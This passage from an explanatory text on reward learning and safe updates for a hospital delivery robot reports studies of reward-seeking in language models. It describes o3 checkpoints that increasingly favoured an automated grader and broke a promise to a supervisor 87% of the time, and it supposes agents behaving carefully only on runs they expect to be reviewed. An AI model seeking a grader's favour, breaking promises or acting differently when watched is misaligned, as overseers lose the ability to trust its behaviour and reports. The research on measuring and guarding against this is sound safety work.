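A language model may also learn that something is scoring it and aim directly for a good score. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*, as distinct from reward hacking, which means earning reward through actions the designers didn't intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a boat in a video game that hacked its reward by spinning in circles to earn points, though it had no concept of reward. By contrast, a model that could cheat on a test but refrains because a grader might notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

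Good behaviour alone therefore can't show whether a model seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for it by changing what models believed:

1. A language model writes thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and memos. In them, the automated grader rewards one kind of behaviour, and users or OpenAI's leaders want the opposite.
2. The researchers train one copy of the tested model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
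3. Both copies do the same tasks. The more their behaviour differs in the grader's favour, the more the model seeks reward.

The documents need two opposing sides because a model that only learned what the grader likes might infer that users like it too.

The researchers applied this to several versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a training run that included no safety training. In 14 coding tests, they looked at neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, later versions favored the grader more, while their choices in conflicts between the other parties changed little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that the task required. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

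| Version of the model | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so testing only that condition would have made it look like the better model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes the same pattern in a test about falsifying reports.

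To validate the measure, the researchers trained three other models to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party each time. Training a model to cheat on its tests raised its measured tendency to follow the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. However, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not replicate the trend on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect may depend on the amount and kind of training.

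*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, December 2026) proposed a framework for explaining such trends, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the paper tested it on several models and training set-ups. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough variety makes it dominate even if it was very rare at the start.

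These studies bear on preference feedback only indirectly. The grader in the o3 experiments was an automated program that scored code, and nobody measured whether the models would side with a human judge in the same way. A planner with weights for minutes and ward crossings can't seek reward in this sense, because it has no representation of the nurse who judges it. A language-model agent knows enough to work out that somebody will rate its deliveries, and it could then behave carefully only on runs that it expects someone to review. Telling the agent that nobody is watching would be a poor test, since models can recognise such statements as tests. Choosing episodes to review at random, after they have finished, at least prevents the agent from knowing in advance which ones will be reviewed.

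### Checks before an update takes effect

Some safety limits should stay fixed regardless of feedback. The robot's controller can enforce a minimum distance from people and a maximum speed, whatever plan it receives, and the planner can discard plans that break these limits before it scores the rest. A large penalty in the score is weaker protection, because retraining can shrink it and a plan's other advantages can outweigh it. The hospital should also count how often the limits take effect. If the controller intervened in 2 of 100 deliveries before an update and 9 of 100 afterwards, the new score is leading the planner to choose more dangerous plans, even if nobody has been hurt.

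Held-out judgements can reveal overfitting only in the kinds of episodes they contain, so some of them should compare plans from the updated planner with plans from the old one. Holding out all of one nurse's answers also shows whether the score works for people whose answers weren't used to train it.

Measures that don't depend on the judge's opinion are the main defence against a shared bias. For the hospital, these could be the closest distance to a person, damaged medicines and late deliveries, all taken from sensors or pharmacy records. Accidents are too rare to be useful alone. If 300 deliveries pass without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), so an engineer can learn more from near misses. The measures must also match the suspected problem. OpenAI had many tests, but its release process had none for sycophancy, so the good results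 were misleading.

Replaying old requests under the old and new settings shows which plans would change. Someone who did not supply the feedback should review the largest changes, the plans whose scores rose most, and a few chosen at random. The plans with the highest scores need the closest look because a hard search is most likely to have found errors there. Reviewers also need the power to stop an update. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behavioural concerns even when the trial results look good.

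Small steps make it easier to find the cause of a problem, but a small change in a weight can cause a large change in behaviour. In the hospital example, raising the crowd weight from 16 to 17 moves the robot from the ward to the corridor, because the switch happens at about 16.7. It is better to limit the share of plans that change, for example to 5% per update, and to try the update on one robot first. Changing one thing at a time would also help, since OpenAI's separate improvements seem to have caused trouble only in combination.

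The hospital needs to keep the previous version ready in case an update goes wrong. A rollback has to restore everything the update changed, including the search heuristic, the stored notes and the instructions. Otherwise, the old weights may run with a heuristic that no longer fits them. OpenAI first changed ChatGPT's written instructions to reduce the harm quickly, then took about 24 hours to restore the old model. A robot can stop using a bad plan sooner if staff have agreed beforehand which readings trigger a rollback and who may order it.

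### Measuring agreement with the judge

The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC) condenses held-out comparisons into one number:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the score and the judge put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs tied only by the score, and Y counts those tied only by the judge. A result of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement. If a score puts 80 of 100 pairs in the same order as the nurse, puts 15 in the opposite order and ties 5 that she does not, the coefficient is 65 / √(100 × 95), or 0.67.

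Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether this number helps engineers who set weights by hand. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, so that it would match an expert's preferences. All saw the total reward of each trajectory, and six also saw the coefficient after every change. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other group. The difference was statistically significant, but with so few people the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Those six also reported less mental workload, although they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

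The researchers then turned the coefficient into a loss, Soft-TAC, for learning a score directly. Soft-TAC replaces the count of agreements with a smooth curve, tanh(α × score difference), where α sets its steepness. It matched or beat the usual cross-entropy loss on three standard control tasks, and it captured different driving styles more distinctly in a realistic racing game.

Højmark's models and the gliding robot show why high agreement isn't enough. Suppose 20 of 100 held-out pairs compare a hard stop with a close glide, and the operators choose the glide every time. A score that agrees with them on all 100 pairs has a TAC of 1. A score that agrees on the other 80 pairs but ranks the hard stop first has a TAC of 0.6. An engineer who picks the score with the higher TAC will pick the one that prefers the dangerous glide.

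Soft-TAC doesn't solve this either. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, as the curve becomes very steep, noisy answers lead to the same best score as clean ones. But the proof requires the chance of a wrong answer to be below 50% for every pair, and the 70% who prefer the glide break that condition. The shape of the curve can also make the bias harder to correct. With α at 1 and the glide already three points ahead, an answer in favour of the hard stop has only 1% of its maximum effect on the score difference, compared with 95% under cross-entropy. This helps when the answer is a mistake, but it also reduces the influence of the one operator who noticed how close the robot came.

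A hospital can learn more from the coefficient by calculating it twice, once from the operators' ordinary answers and once from a smaller set of answers from safety staff who see the complete record and the distance readings. If an update raises the first number and lowers the second, the hospital should delay it until somebody has watched the pairs on which the two groups disagree.
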